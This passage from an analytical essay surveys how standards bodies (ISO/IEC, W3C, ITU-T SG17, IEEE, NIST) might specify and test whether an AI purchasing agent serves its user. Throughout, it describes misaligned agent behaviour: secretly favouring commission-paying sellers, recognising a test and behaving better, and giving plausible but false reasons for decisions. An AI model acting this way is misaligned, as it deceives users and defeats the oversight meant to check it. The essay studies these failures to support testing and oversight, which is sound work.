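A Technical Specification seems the natural choice for AI agents, because ISO/IEC permit one when a subject "is still under development". It is also easier to pass. A vote of 20 to 10 among the P-members is just enough to approve a Technical Specification but too few to approve an International Standard.

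The drafting rules in Part 2 also apply to Technical Specifications, so a clause that uses "shall" must be verifiable there too. But a Technical Specification lets the committee publish a test in which it has only moderate confidence. ISO/IEC allow competing Technical Specifications if they do not conflict with an existing International Standard. One specification could score purchases against the user's recorded preferences, another could use a panel of judges, and experience might show which works better.

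The word "provisional" may be misleading. Under ISO/IEC's new maintenance rules, which take effect in May 2027, a committee must review the first edition of a Technical Specification within five years. It can then confirm the document for up to 12 years at a time, with no limit on the number of confirmations. Only the Publicly Available Specification has an expiry date, and ISO and IEC withdraw it if the committee has not converted it into another type of document by then. The expiry date makes it attractive for a test that everyone expects to become obsolete. But it requires less consensus, so ISO advises against using it alone as a basis for internationally accepted conformity assessment.

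A committee can discuss loyalty most freely in a Technical Report, but this type of document does the least to bring it about. It may not contain requirements, recommendations or permissions, or anything that implies it is normative. ISO/IEC made the written rule stricter in 2021 by adding this ban, which the definition in the 2018 edition of Part 2 did not include. The committee could still use a report to describe known cases of disloyal agents, compare the available benchmarks, and explain the reasons for particular requirements in a related standard.

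### Letting the supplier declare a value

Sometimes a committee knows how to measure a characteristic but cannot agree on how much is enough. In that case, Clause 5.9 of Part 2 allows the standard to require the supplier to state the value without specifying what it must be.

The provider of the purchasing agent might have to state how often the agent bought a lower-ranked offer in the annex's test. One provider might declare 0.3 per cent and another 3 per cent, and buyers could decide whether the difference was worth paying for. A declared value is a factual claim that somebody else can check, unlike a guarantee, which is a promise about what the provider will do if things go wrong.

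Clause 5.9 avoids the argument over the pass mark, but it still needs a shared test. If each provider chose its own shopping tasks, the two percentages would not be comparable, and the worse agent might get the better score.

ISO/IEC also do not allow a declared figure to replace a set limit in health and safety requirements. This is sensible because a user can reasonably accept a small risk of overpaying by €25 in return for a cheaper subscription, but a wrong choice by an agent that orders medicines could injure someone who never saw the declared figure. For that agent, the committee would have to set the limit itself or leave the requirement out.

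### Guidance without certificates: ISO 26000

A committee can give up requirements throughout an entire document. ISO 26000, the International Standard on social responsibility, contains only guidance. ISO adopted it in September 2010 after a five-year process. It covers matters such as human rights and working conditions, where people often agree broadly on the aim but disagree deeply about what an organisation must do to achieve it.

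The drafters foresaw that companies would want certificates anyway, and they strengthened the warning against this at a meeting in Quebec City in May 2009. In the published scope, ISO's *Guidance on social responsibility* (2010) describes any offer to certify, or claim to be certified, as a misrepresentation and a misuse of the standard. A certificate could not demonstrate conformity because the standard contains no requirements to conform to. The scope also rules out regulatory and contractual use.

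The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates standards work in the United States, repeated the message two months after the adoption. ANSI's *It's Crystal Clear* (2010) pointed out that ISO 26000 has no requirements that anyone could audit an organisation or its management system against.

Some participants thought that certification would be harmful even if it were possible. Gürtler (2012), in *Temptations of ISO 26000*, wrote that it seemed "counter-productive to substantive social responsibility". One argument against certification is that responsible behaviour changes with circumstances, so an audit of fixed points misses what matters. Gürtler had represented European industry in the project and later worked on it for the International Chamber of Commerce. Businesses have a reason to prefer advice to audits, though this does not make the argument wrong.

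The purchasing-agent committee could follow this example and publish guidance on loyalty. The guidance could cover commissions, shared accounts and the user who insists on a leaky washing machine without reducing any of them to a pass or fail. But it would not give buyers a simple way to tell a loyal agent from a disloyal one, which is what many of them want most. The history of ISO 26000 also suggests that the committee should state this limit bluntly in the scope before anyone starts selling certificates.

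### Testable criteria only: the web accessibility guidelines

W3C did the opposite with its Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which explain how to make websites usable for people with disabilities. The first version, from 1999, included an untestable provision at its highest priority level that required web authors to use the clearest and simplest language appropriate for a site's content. This is good advice, but two reviewers can easily disagree about whether a tax authority could have explained a deduction more simply.

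In WCAG 2, published in 2008 and also known as ISO/IEC 40500, W3C separated aims from requirements. The aims are broad guidelines, such as making text readable and understandable, which W3C acknowledges are not testable. Each guideline has testable "success criteria", and only these count towards conformity. One criterion sets a minimum contrast of 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background, which software can calculate. Others need human judgement, for example to decide whether the description of an image serves the same purpose as the image. While drafting, W3C considered a criterion reliably testable by people if at least 80 per cent of knowledgeable evaluators would agree on the result.

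Clear language did not fit easily into this scheme. Its nearest successor is a criterion on reading level. If a text demands more than a lower secondary education, not counting proper names and titles, the site must offer a simpler version or additional help. A tester can check this with a readability formula, but these formulas mainly measure the length of words and sentences, so a confusing text can still pass.

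W3C also put the criterion at Level AAA, the strictest of its three levels, although the provision had been among the most important in the first version. Laws and procurement rules usually require Level AA, so most sites never have to meet the criterion.

The testability rule particularly disadvantaged people with cognitive and learning disabilities, because many of their needs concern whether a page makes sense to them, which is harder to test than colour contrast. W3C warns in WCAG 2 that even content at Level AAA will not be accessible to everyone, particularly in the cognitive, language and learning areas. It later collected much of its advice for these users in a separate informative document, which nobody has to follow to claim conformity.

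It is harder to say how much these users lost in practice. The old provision may have persuaded some authors to write more simply, but nobody could reliably measure who had complied. The testable criteria have clearly helped other people, since a blind user can show that a site fails by pointing to a missing image description. But a site can meet every criterion its regulator asks for and still confuse many of its visitors.

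W3C has tried to deal with this in drafts of WCAG 3. The first public draft, in January 2021, restored a guideline on using common, clear words and proposed ratings from 0 to 4 instead of a pass or fail. A rating lets a site get credit for language that is mostly clear, though evaluators still have to agree on the difference between a 2 and a 3.

Drafts from 2024 and 2025 contain a different device called an assertion, which is an organisation's documented statement about a procedure it follows to improve accessibility, such as testing its pages with users who have cognitive disabilities. The provider of a purchasing agent could similarly assert that its staff review a sample of purchases every month to see whether commissions influenced them. An auditor could check the records of those reviews, but she could not determine from them whether the agent had picked the €520 washing machine for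 the guarantee or for the commission.

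## Postponing the test: preparatory work at ITU and test methods at ISO

A standards body can start work on a property long before it can measure it. It can agree on terms, collect use cases, list the gaps in existing standards and compare possible measurements. The drafting rules on requirements allow this, because such documents impose no requirements. The purchasing-agent committee could keep loyalty on its agenda for years without publishing a clause that a provider could claim to meet.

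ITU-T is doing preparatory work for AI agents in Study Group 17 (SG17), which writes its security standards. ISO and IEC have instead started with general methods for testing AI systems.

### Study Group 17's agent programme

ITU-T divides the work of a study group into "Questions", which are standing areas of study with their own experts. SG17 created Question 16, on the security of AI, at an online meeting on 9 April 2026. It reported this in ITU's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), a letter to the organisations that develop the internet's technical standards. By the end of its next meeting, in Geneva from 1 to 10 June, SG17 had 25 work items on agents, of which eight were already in progress and 17 were new.

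A work item is a document that the group has agreed to write. In June, SG17 accepted 71 of the 78 new items that members proposed across all its security subjects (ITU, 2026), so a work item shows that some members want a document, but not that anyone knows how to write it. SG17 approved none of the agent texts in June. The most advanced of these, on security requirements for AI systems in general, entered ITU-T's slower approval procedure.

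Most of the items deal with familiar security problems, such as how agents prove their identity, call outside tools and protect data. Only one of the 17 new items, XSTR.magAI-behavior, includes misaligned behaviour in its published scope.

The description of Question 16 in ITU's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) security* includes a more ambitious idea, a "trust control plane" for agents. In a telephone or computer network, the control plane determines where traffic goes, and other equipment carries it. SG17 wants a similar layer that determines from moment to moment what an agent may do, so that the agent's operation stays "aligned with human-defined objectives and policy constraints".

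This resembles the committee's clause but does not specify which human defines the objectives. The user of a purchasing agent sets a limit of €600, and the provider may tell the agent to prefer sellers that pay commission. Both are human-defined objectives, and a control plane could enforce either.

### What a focus group can produce

In June SG17 also approved the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI, which ITU launched on 9 July at its AI for Good summit in Geneva. Experts from outside ITU can take part. ITU (2026) expects the group to produce common definitions, reference architectures, trust frameworks, benchmarks and a plan for future standards.

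None of these will be a Recommendation, though ITU explains that the parent study group can upgrade a focus group's work through its normal approval procedures. If the focus group agreed on a benchmark for loyal purchasing, it would approve the text by consensus and include it in its final report to SG17. SG17 would then need to add the subject to its work programme, have its own experts turn the text into a draft Recommendation, and send the draft through the fast or the slow procedure. Members could weaken or drop the benchmark at any of these steps.

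Study groups would probably have to rewrite whatever a focus group delivered. ITU (2024) notes in its rules for focus groups that study groups have commonly needed to rework such deliverables, because many focus group participants had no experience of developing technical specifications.

The French Ministry of the Interior was due to host the group's first meeting at UNESCO in Paris on 30 November and 1 December 2026, according to *SAVE THE DATE! Paris Week 2026* (2026), a notice from the Secure Identity Alliance, an industry association that supports the group. ITU does not appear to have published any results of the meeting yet. The second meeting is planned for 19 January 2027 in Geneva, one day before SG17's next full meeting begins, so SG17 is unlikely to have much finished material to discuss at that full meeting.

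The alliance also writes that 42 member states and 400 participants from 54 countries established the group. These figures closely match the attendance at SG17's June meeting, which approved the group but also dealt with dozens of other subjects. They are therefore a poor guide to how many people will work in the group.

### "Should be trusted to act"

In the group's terms of reference, ITU argues that the core question about an agent is "whether, and under what conditions, that entity should be trusted to act", and that knowing its identity is not enough to answer this. ITU treats trust as changing over time, so other systems must keep re-evaluating an agent based on its behaviour, its context, the powers its user has delegated to it and its compliance with technical policies.

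The user of the purchasing agent has much the same question, but the planned measurements are narrower than this language suggests. ITU lists criteria and benchmarks for security, privacy, safety, resilience, accountability, human oversight and traceability. These are examples, so the group could add loyalty. The more serious limitation is that, under this objective, the group is to assess "trust and digital identity systems", meaning the systems that identify and authorise people and agents. Such a system could identify an agent correctly and pass every benchmark even if the agent works for the seller rather than the user.

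ITU's public announcement is broader and promises benchmarks "for the continuous assessment of AI agents". Amir Banifatemi, one of the group's two chairs, said at the launch that "trustworthiness tells us how that actor can be expected to behave". Such a prediction would need evidence from the agents themselves.

The terms of reference also exclude "AI governance", without defining it. If this means legislation and public policy, the exclusion does little harm to a future test. But if the members take it to also include decisions such as who the principal is, the group could design a format for reporting trust without being able to settle what the reports should measure. The boundary is already unclear, since one suggested deliverable covers "governance structures" such as oversight and escalation.

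The group could still supply part of a future test. It plans to study how an agent can carry a record of what its user has delegated to it, with payments as one use case. In the hotel example, a tester could use such a record to determine whether the agent was acting for the owner or the housekeeper.

### Inferring intent from what an agent does

The terms of reference address behaviour most directly in the study of "behavioural trust signals". The suggested work includes defining an agent's normal behaviour, detecting departures from it and inferring intent from sequences of actions. The work would produce a list of signal types and a common data format for reporting them.

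A single purchase is very weak evidence of an agent's intent, because a loyal agent and one swayed by the commission could both buy the €520 washing machine and leave identical logs.

A long series of purchases is more informative. Suppose that a loyal agent would buy from a seller that pays commission in 50 per cent of cases, and a swayed agent in 60 per cent. An observer who starts with no opinion about which kind of agent she is watching sees one purchase from such a seller. The odds that the agent is swayed become 0.6 to 0.5, which is a probability of about 55 per cent. If she sees 100 independent purchases, 60 of them from such sellers, the odds are

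(0.6/0.5)⁶⁰ × (0.4/0.5)⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5,

or a probability of about 88 per cent.

This calculation depends on the observer knowing what a loyal agent would have done. If the sellers that pay commission also offer better machines, a loyal agent might buy from them 60 per cent of the time too, and the 100 purchases would not show whether the agent was loyal. To work out how often a loyal agent would buy from those sellers, the observer needs to know what each user wanted, which is the information missing from the original clause.

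Detecting unusual behaviour has a different weakness. It works well when an agent's behaviour changes, for example when a hijacked agent suddenly starts sending money to a new account. But if an agent has favoured the same sellers since its first day, the monitor has no change to detect.

### Controls for misaligned behaviour

XSTR.magAI-behavior is a planned Technical Report on controls for agents that pursue several objectives. SG17 wants it to cover "emergent, misaligned and multi-objective behaviours" and their security consequences. It will draw partly on system cards, the documents in which AI developers describe their tests of a new model. It will also use a mathematical correspondence between decisions based on several criteria and decisions by several voters.

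The correspondence treats each criterion as a voter who ranks the options. Suppose an agent compares washing machines A, B and C on three criteria of equal weight:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A | B | C |
| Guarantee | B | C | A |
| Noise | C | A | B |

A beats B on price and noise, B beats C on price and guarantee, and C beats A on guarantee and noise. Each machine loses to one of the others by two criteria to one, so there is no overall winner. If the agent compares two machines and then compares the better one with the third, the order determines which machine it buys. It buys C if it starts with A and B, and A if it starts with B and C. A provider that controlled the order could steer users towards a seller that pays commission without instructing the agent to do so.

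Such results can help engineers see where an agent with several objectives is open to manipulation, but a tester cannot use them to determine how much weight the user gives to noise or whether the provider's revenue should count as a criterion.

SG17 is also planning controls on agents' behaviour, which are different from measurements of it. A control might block any purchase that costs more than the cheapest suitable offer unless the user approves it. This would reduce the damage an agent does, but might not change its tendency to favour certain sellers. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a draft from an association for the testing of security software, makes a similar distinction. It says testers should record cases in which the AI model itself refuses an unsafe instruction separately from cases in which the security product stops the action. A test of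 SG17's controls would need the same separation, because otherwise a disloyal agent could appear loyal when a filter was blocking its actions.

### Requirements first, methods later

*Security evaluation methods for Artificial Intelligence agent* (2025), ITU SG17's work programme entry for XSTR.sem-AIA, notes that existing standards describe what agents need to be secure, but that standardised guidance on evaluating their security is still lacking. The planned report will define indicators for four groups of capabilities (perception and cognition, planning, memory, and action) and recommend a test method for each indicator.

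SG17 aims to finish this report in December 2027. ITU's *Security requirements and guidelines for Artificial Intelligence agent* gives an earlier target, March 2027, for a Recommendation on that subject. If both dates hold, companies will be able to claim to meet SG17's security requirements for agents for about nine months before its guide to evaluating them appears.

The two documents will also differ in status, because ITU-T classes Technical Reports as non-normative, so the methods in XSTR.sem-AIA will be advice even when the report is finished. Two laboratories could follow ITU's guidance and still use different methods to check the same agent against the same requirements.

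| Document | Subject | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| F.748.46 | Requirements and evaluation methods for agents | Recommendation | Approved March 2025 |
| X.S-AIA | Security requirements for agents | Recommendation | Target March 2027 |
| XSTR.sem-AIA | Methods for evaluating agents' security | Technical Report | Target December 2027 |
| XSTR.magAI-behavior | Controls for misaligned behaviour | Technical Report | New in June 2026 |
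| XSTR.atcp | Trust scores tied to an agent's identity | Technical Report | New in June 2026 |

Some members want to go further in a narrower field. In August 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology proposed a new item on security testing for agents that manage telecommunication networks, according to ITU's list of contributions (2026). A narrower field makes a test easier to write because there are fewer cases to cover. But the proposed item is still about security, and an agent that resists every outside attack can still favour the company that built it.

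### What a signature on a trust score proves

The third item, XSTR.atcp, goes straight to reporting results. SG17 plans a structure for trust scores, a way to express each score's uncertainty, and a procedure for combining scores when several agents work together. Cryptography would bind each score to an agent's verified identity. SG17 calls this the "measurement layer" beneath its trust frameworks.

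A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one that a laboratory keeps secret and one that it publishes. The laboratory writes a statement, for example that a particular agent scored 0.99 on a given date, and computes the signature from the statement and the secret key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact statement. If a provider changes 0.99 to 0.999, or copies the signature onto a statement about a different agent, the check fails.

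This protects against forgery and shows who is to blame for a bad score. But the check uses only the statement, the signature and the public key, not the agent's purchases. If the laboratory's shopping tasks were too easy, or the agent recognised the test and behaved better than usual, the signature on the score of 0.99 would still be valid. Stating the score's uncertainty would not reveal such errors either, because a bound like 3/n accounts only for chance.

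Combining scores can then make an error larger. Suppose one agent chooses a washing machine and another pays for it, and each has a score of 0.99, meaning that it does its part loyally 99 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, the purchase goes well with probability 0.99², or about 98 per cent. But if both scores come from the same flawed test and the true figure for each agent is 0.90, the purchase goes well only 81 per cent of the time, even though every signature in the chain is valid.

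The document's legal weight is also confusing. SG17 calls the planned cryptographic methods "normative", but it has marked XSTR.atcp for approval by "agreement", the route it uses for non-normative texts. A company that cited the report as an ITU standard for measuring trust would overstate its authority. ITU (2026) lists a revised draft from August, submitted by a Ukrainian company under the title "Agent trust confidence primitives". Only ITU members can read it, so outside researchers cannot yet examine how it defines a score.

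### An existing method, for capabilities

ITU-T has already published a framework for evaluating agents. Recommendation F.748.46, from Study Group 21 in 2025, covers the core capabilities of individual agents, according to ITU's comparison with other standards.

Capabilities are easier to evaluate because the tester can usually define success without asking whose interests the agent serves. The tester can check whether a purchasing agent found both washing machines, read the guarantee terms correctly and completed the payment. An agent could do all of this and still buy the €520 machine because of the commission. A more capable agent might be harder to catch, since it could explain its choice better.

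ITU lists F.748.46 alongside Study Group 21's other agent projects, which deal with communication between agents, collaboration among them and the platforms they run on. A loyalty test would not fit naturally into any of these other projects.

### ISO and IEC's testing series

SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI, is writing a series on testing, numbered 42119. Part 2, a Technical Specification published in 2025, gives an overview of how to test AI systems. It builds on ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, the general standards for software testing, in which each project writes its own completion criteria into its test plan. This organizes testers' work but does not set a limit that a certifier could apply, such as a maximum number of bad purchases.

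Part 8, which SC 42 was still drafting in 2025, is closer to the committee's problem. It concerns the quality of generative AI systems that take a text prompt and return text, and covers both benchmarking and red teaming. A benchmark measures a system's failure rate on a fixed set of tasks. In red teaming, people or programs search for inputs that cause the worst failures, so the number of failures they find depends on their skill, time and access to the system.

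If a red team made the purchasing agent choose the wrong seller, that would show that the agent can be disloyal. A team that failed after two days would have shown much less, because a better team might have succeeded in an hour. A standard could make such results easier to compare by fixing the testers' time, access and expertise and requiring them to report all three. SC 42 would still have to choose a pass mark or leave it to regulators and buyers.

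Besides returning text, a purchasing agent searches, compares offers and spends money over many steps, so a method that tests single prompts would miss failures that appear only partway through a long task.

SC 42's vocabulary is another difficulty. Its 2022 terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals, but doesn't mention a principal. ITU's focus group defines agents as acting "on behalf of users". A committee that started from the ISO and IEC definition would have to add the principal before it could write a clause about loyalty. It is unclear whether SC 42 has started a project on testing whom an agent serves. ITU's *LS on SG17 new work item XSTR.sem-AIA* (2026) names SC 42 among the groups SG17 wants to work with on evaluation methods, so the two bodies have a chance to reconcile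 their terms.

### Whether it is worth waiting

The difference between these definitions is a good reason for preparatory work. If one laboratory measures obedience to instructions and another measures the user's welfare, they will disagree about the leaky washing machine however carefully they test. Shared terms would at least let them see why. A list of gaps would also help. If the focus group stated that there is no accepted test of whose interest an agent serves, other committees could cite this when a member proposed an untested clause, and researchers would know what to work on.

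The usual objection is that this work is slow. The technology news site The Next Web called a focus group "a slow instrument" in *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026) and expected companies to set their own standards in the meantime. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs SG17, had already said at the launch that the group was "deliberately taking the time to get the foundations right". His position seems reasonable for loyalty, because nobody has a good test that a Recommendation published next month could include.

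The order in which the documents appear is a bigger worry. SG17 is drafting at least two other texts on what trust means without waiting for the focus group's definitions. One is a general report on trust in telecommunications, and another is a Recommendation on a trust framework for networks run by agents. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* had already described trust as a set of design characteristics such as security, privacy, safety and resilience. An agent could score well on all four and still favour the wrong seller, but a buyer who saw a high "trust score" would probably assume it covered loyalty too.

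Once companies have built a field for trust scores into their software, they will fill it with whatever numbers they have. One provider might report how often its agent resists hijacking, and another how often users complain. Other agents would use both numbers to decide automatically whether to do business. If researchers later developed a sound test of loyalty, its results would compete with scores that buyers and software already relied on.

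SG17 could reduce this risk without stopping its work by requiring every score to be published with the property tested, the test used and the version of the agent. It could also forbid general labels such as "trusted" where no test exists. A statement that an agent "bought a lower-ranked offer in 3 of 1,000 appliance trials" is less attractive in an advertisement, but buyers can see from it what the laboratory did.

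It is also uncertain how widely the vocabulary will spread. About two thirds of the 221 written contributions to SG17's June meeting came from South Korea and China, and only one came from the United States. These figures cover all of SG17's subjects, and companies can adopt a standard they did not help to write. But American companies make many of the most widely used agents. If they keep their own definitions, a provider could choose whichever meaning of "trusted" its agent already satisfies.

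## Requiring what can be measured: identity, permission, logs and transparency

A committee that cannot test for loyalty, and does not want to wait until someone can, may write a substitute requirement. It names the property it wants, but attaches the "shall" to something observable that it expects to go with that property. For example, CEN wanted tables that would not injure people, so it required rounded edges.

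A substitute can serve as evidence of the property. Suppose half of all purchasing agents are loyal and half favour sellers that pay commission, and the committee requires providers to publish their commission rates. If 95 per cent of the loyal agents' providers comply but only 60 per cent of the others do, the probability that a conforming agent is loyal is

0.95/(0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61.

This probability is a little better than 50 per cent, but that may not last. If buyers start to insist on conformity, the remaining providers have a reason to publish their rates too. Once 95 per cent of them do so, the probability falls back to 50 per cent.

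A substitute can also reduce harm directly. A rounded edge prevents cuts whether or not the manufacturer cares about its customers. Most substitutes that standards bodies have chosen for AI agents are more useful for reducing harm directly than as evidence of how an agent tends to behave.

### Transparency in levels: IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021, IEEE's standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, is a clear example of the method. IEEE (2021) describes its contents as "measurable, testable levels of transparency". According to *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), the drafters based these levels on how much a particular person can find out about a system, from nothing to a detailed timeline of events. Measuring transparency had seemed impossible at first, because it is not a single physical quantity like energy consumption.

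They distinguished five groups of people: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0, meaning no transparency, up to 5. Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two of the draft's scales, as they apply to robots:

| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
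| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's outputs |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The same log in a standard format, with high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if...?" | The same log, with the reasons for those decisions |
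| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The assessor only has to determine whether the feature is demonstrably present. For example, level 2 for accident investigators can be tested on a purchasing agent, which has no sensors or motors but receives offers from sellers, takes instructions from its user and places orders. A tester could set up a shop that keeps its own records, tell the agent to buy a washing machine, and compare the agent's log with the shop's. If the agent received two offers at 10:02 and ordered the €520 machine at 10:04, its log should contain the offers, the instruction and the order, with the right times. Two laboratories are unlikely to disagree about whether it does.

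Level 4 is harder to check, although it looks like a small addition. The assessor can see that the log contains a reason for each decision, but not whether it was the real reason. The draft defines transparency as a transfer of *honest* information, and Winfield and colleagues write that false or deceptive information does not comply. The drafters replaced a vague property with a list of features, but those features cannot guarantee the honesty that the definition still requires. This mattered less in 2021, when they considered self-explanation beyond the state of the art in robotics. A language model can now produce a fluent reason for any purchase, and Mythos 5 persuaded itself that its victim was simulated, which suggests that such reasons may be unreliable.

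The draft also set a very low threshold for compliance. A system had to reach level 1 for only one of the five groups, so a purchasing agent with a good user manual would have complied. Winfield and colleagues therefore say that it would be misleading just to call a system compliant, and that the provider should report the level for each group along with the evidence. They illustrate this with RoboTED, a fictional robot teddy bear. One of its risks is that a child may come to believe the bear cares for them. RoboTED reaches level 1 for users partly because its manual warns parents about this, although the warning doesn't make the bear any less likely to deceive the child.

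The published IEEE standard covers software such as chatbots and includes economic harm in its scope, so it probably applies to a purchasing agent. However, it excludes the transparency of one system to another, so its levels do not specify what a purchasing agent should disclose to a seller's agent, such as whom it is buying for.

### Counting errors in what the agent writes

P7022, IEEE's project on trustworthy generative AI in enterprises, would measure the reliability of systems that companies use for work such as finance, customer service and planning. It has not yet produced a standard. The scope in IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists these metrics:

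- the rate of unsupported claims
- citation coverage, and how complete the record of sources is
- how accurately the system attributes claims to the material it retrieved
- whether results are reproducible under controlled prompts
- how often each type of failure occurs in each class of task.

Providers would have to support their claims of conformity with evidence such as versioned evaluation sets, model cards (short documents that describe a model and its tests) and trace logs. Versioning would let a buyer find out whether two agents faced the same questions, and whether a provider's score improved because the agent got better or because the questions got easier.

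Suppose the hotel's purchasing agent writes a report to justify its choice between the two washing machines. The report makes eight factual claims and cites a source for six of them. If citation coverage means the share of claims with a cited source, the report's coverage is 75 per cent. A checker opens the six sources and finds that one doesn't support the claim attached to it. If she also finds no support for the two uncited claims, three of the eight claims are unsupported, or 37.5 per cent. Checkers may disagree about borderline cases, but they can all examine the same sources.

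Suppose a better agent cites a sound source for all eight claims, including the longer guarantee, but leaves out the commission. It gets a perfect score on both metrics. The omission might still count as a failure under P7022, which lists omitting critical information as a failure, if the working group decides that an undisclosed commission is critical. The agent would then have to mention the €26. The user would know about the conflict of interest, but not whether it had changed the agent's choice.

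The scope excludes controls on multi-step autonomous planning, as well as corrective mechanisms. The working group plans to define some agent failures, such as using the wrong tool or doing tasks in an unintended order, which a test could then count. But an agent can also be disloyal in how it plans a search, for example by stopping as soon as it finds a suitable machine from a seller that pays commission. Every claim in the agent's report could be true, and the standard would contain no control on the plan that produced the report.

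P8000.1 has the more ambitious title "Standard for a Method to Assess the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems". IEEE approved a modified version of the project in September 2025, and the working group approved a first draft on 22 April 2026. The draft must still pass IEEE's ballot. The group's announcement does not describe the method, so it is unclear whether "trustworthiness" will include loyalty or combine only properties that are easier to measure.

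### Who the agent is and what it may do

NIST has concentrated on identity and permission, which ITU's SG17 is also working on. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) proposed a project on the subject in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The project would apply existing standards to agents, and the NCCoE asked the public how to do it.

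The purchasing agent might first get its own identifier, so that a shop can distinguish it from its user. It would then authenticate, or prove its identity, with a cryptographic key. When the user delegates a task to the agent, an authorisation server would issue a token, a small digital record of what the agent may do. The token might allow one purchase of a home appliance for up to €600 within the next 24 hours. The payment service would check the token before releasing any money, and the log would link the payment to both the agent and the user.

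A tester can check each step by presenting an expired token, using another agent's key, or trying to pay €601. If the payment service accepts any of these, the system fails the test.

Many users currently skip all this and give the agent their own password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, by two of the project's leaders, warns that nobody can then tell whether the user or the agent made a transaction. It also criticises long-lived keys, because anyone who finds one can use it. Tokens that expire quickly and work only with the agent's own cryptographic key reduce this risk.

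The principle of least privilege, that an agent should have only the access it needs for its task, is harder to apply. A program that always does the same thing has predictable needs, but a purchasing agent might discover halfway through that it needs the dimensions of the user's kitchen, which are in her email. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege when an agent's "required actions might not be fully predictable", but don't offer an answer. If the user grants access to all her email at the start, the agent has far more than it needs. If it has to ask every time, she may get used to clicking "allow". NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to attacks in which criminals send so many login requests that the victim eventually approves one.

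Booth and colleagues also ask how an agent could convey the intent of its actions and log that intent in a tamper-proof way. Such a log, like a signature on a trust score, would protect the agent's statement from changes but would not ensure that the statement was true.

The project will initially focus on agents inside organisations. It excludes external agents from untrusted sources, although NIST may address public-facing and individual agents later. The hotel might therefore benefit before the woman who is buying a machine for her home. The planned result is a voluntary practice guide with example systems. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper. The NCCoE has published a summary of the comments and is still collecting more, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for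 "super intelligence" and replaces "AI").

One reader of NIST's post objected that "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposes to remedy this by letting agents act in sensitive settings only if they have a certificate for safe behaviour. A certificate for loyalty would leave the committee with the same problem, because a certifier would need a test for loyalty before issuing it.

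### Whether somebody can stop it

ISO and IEC published TS 8200, a Technical Specification on controllability, in April 2024. They recommend controllability for systems whose techniques "cannot provide full explainability or verifiable behaviours". This is an unusually direct argument for requiring that people at least be able to intervene when they can't verify what a system will do.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) sets two conditions. The system must represent its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions, so that its state changes.

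The purchasing agent's states might be searching, comparing, waiting for approval, paying and finished. A tester could send a stop instruction in each state and see whether the agent stops, how long it takes and what it leaves behind. ISO/IEC also recommend that each state last long enough for people to test it and act on it. If the agent moves from comparing to paying in a tenth of a second, a stop button does little to help the user. The committee could therefore require the agent to wait a minute before any payment above €100. Stopping the agent after the payment has gone through does not bring the money back, so the user has to rely on the shop's returns policy.

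TS 8200 doesn't assume who the controller is. A provider could meet both conditions with a control panel that only its own staff can use. For the controls to benefit the user, the committee would have to add that they belong to her. It can write that as a testable requirement once it has decided who the principal is.

The user also needs a reason to intervene. She would probably stop an agent that was about to spend €900, but not one that reported it was about to buy a good machine for €520, well within her limit.

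### What the log contains

The forthcoming standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, covers what an AI system should record, when, and who should have access. The 2025 draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), groups the events that trigger a log entry into three categories: ordinary operation, such as a user's request and its outcome; automated monitoring, which might detect an attack or a change in the model's performance; and human oversight. The draft does not list a conflict of interest as a triggering event.

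The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final stage in the spring of 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The German standards body DIN already calls it ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the German edition as a project (*Artificial intelligence*, DIN, 2026).

ISO/IEC acknowledge that the value of logs depends on the quality of the data and on whether anyone has the skills and tools to interpret them, and that logging can slow the system down. They also acknowledge that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. This is a serious problem for investigations of past purchases. If the provider recorded offers and orders but not commissions, an auditor who becomes suspicious a year later may be unable to find out which sellers were paying at the time.

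The committee could add the missing fields by requiring the agent to log the user's recorded preferences, every offer it considered, the commission on each offer and the agent's version. An auditor could then look for cases in which two offers were equally good for the user and only one paid a commission. If she found 400 such cases, an agent that ignored commissions would choose the offer with the commission about 200 times. The standard deviation is √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10, so the number would usually fall between 180 and 220. Such an agent would very rarely choose the offer with the commission 240 times.

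She would still have to rule out other causes. Perhaps the sellers that pay commission also appear first in the search results, and the agent favours whatever is listed first. She could check this by replaying some cases with the order reversed and others with the commission moved to different sellers. A good log can therefore support something close to the missing test, but only for a purchase that has already happened, and only if the preferences in the log are what the user really wanted.

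### An agent that meets every requirement

Suppose the purchasing agent conforms to all of these documents. It has its own identity and a valid token for €600. It stops when the user tells it to, logs every offer and order, and explains its choice with accurate citations. It then buys the €520 machine because the seller pays commission, and the user, who values the longer guarantee at €15, is €25 worse off.

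The substitutes do much better against other breaches:

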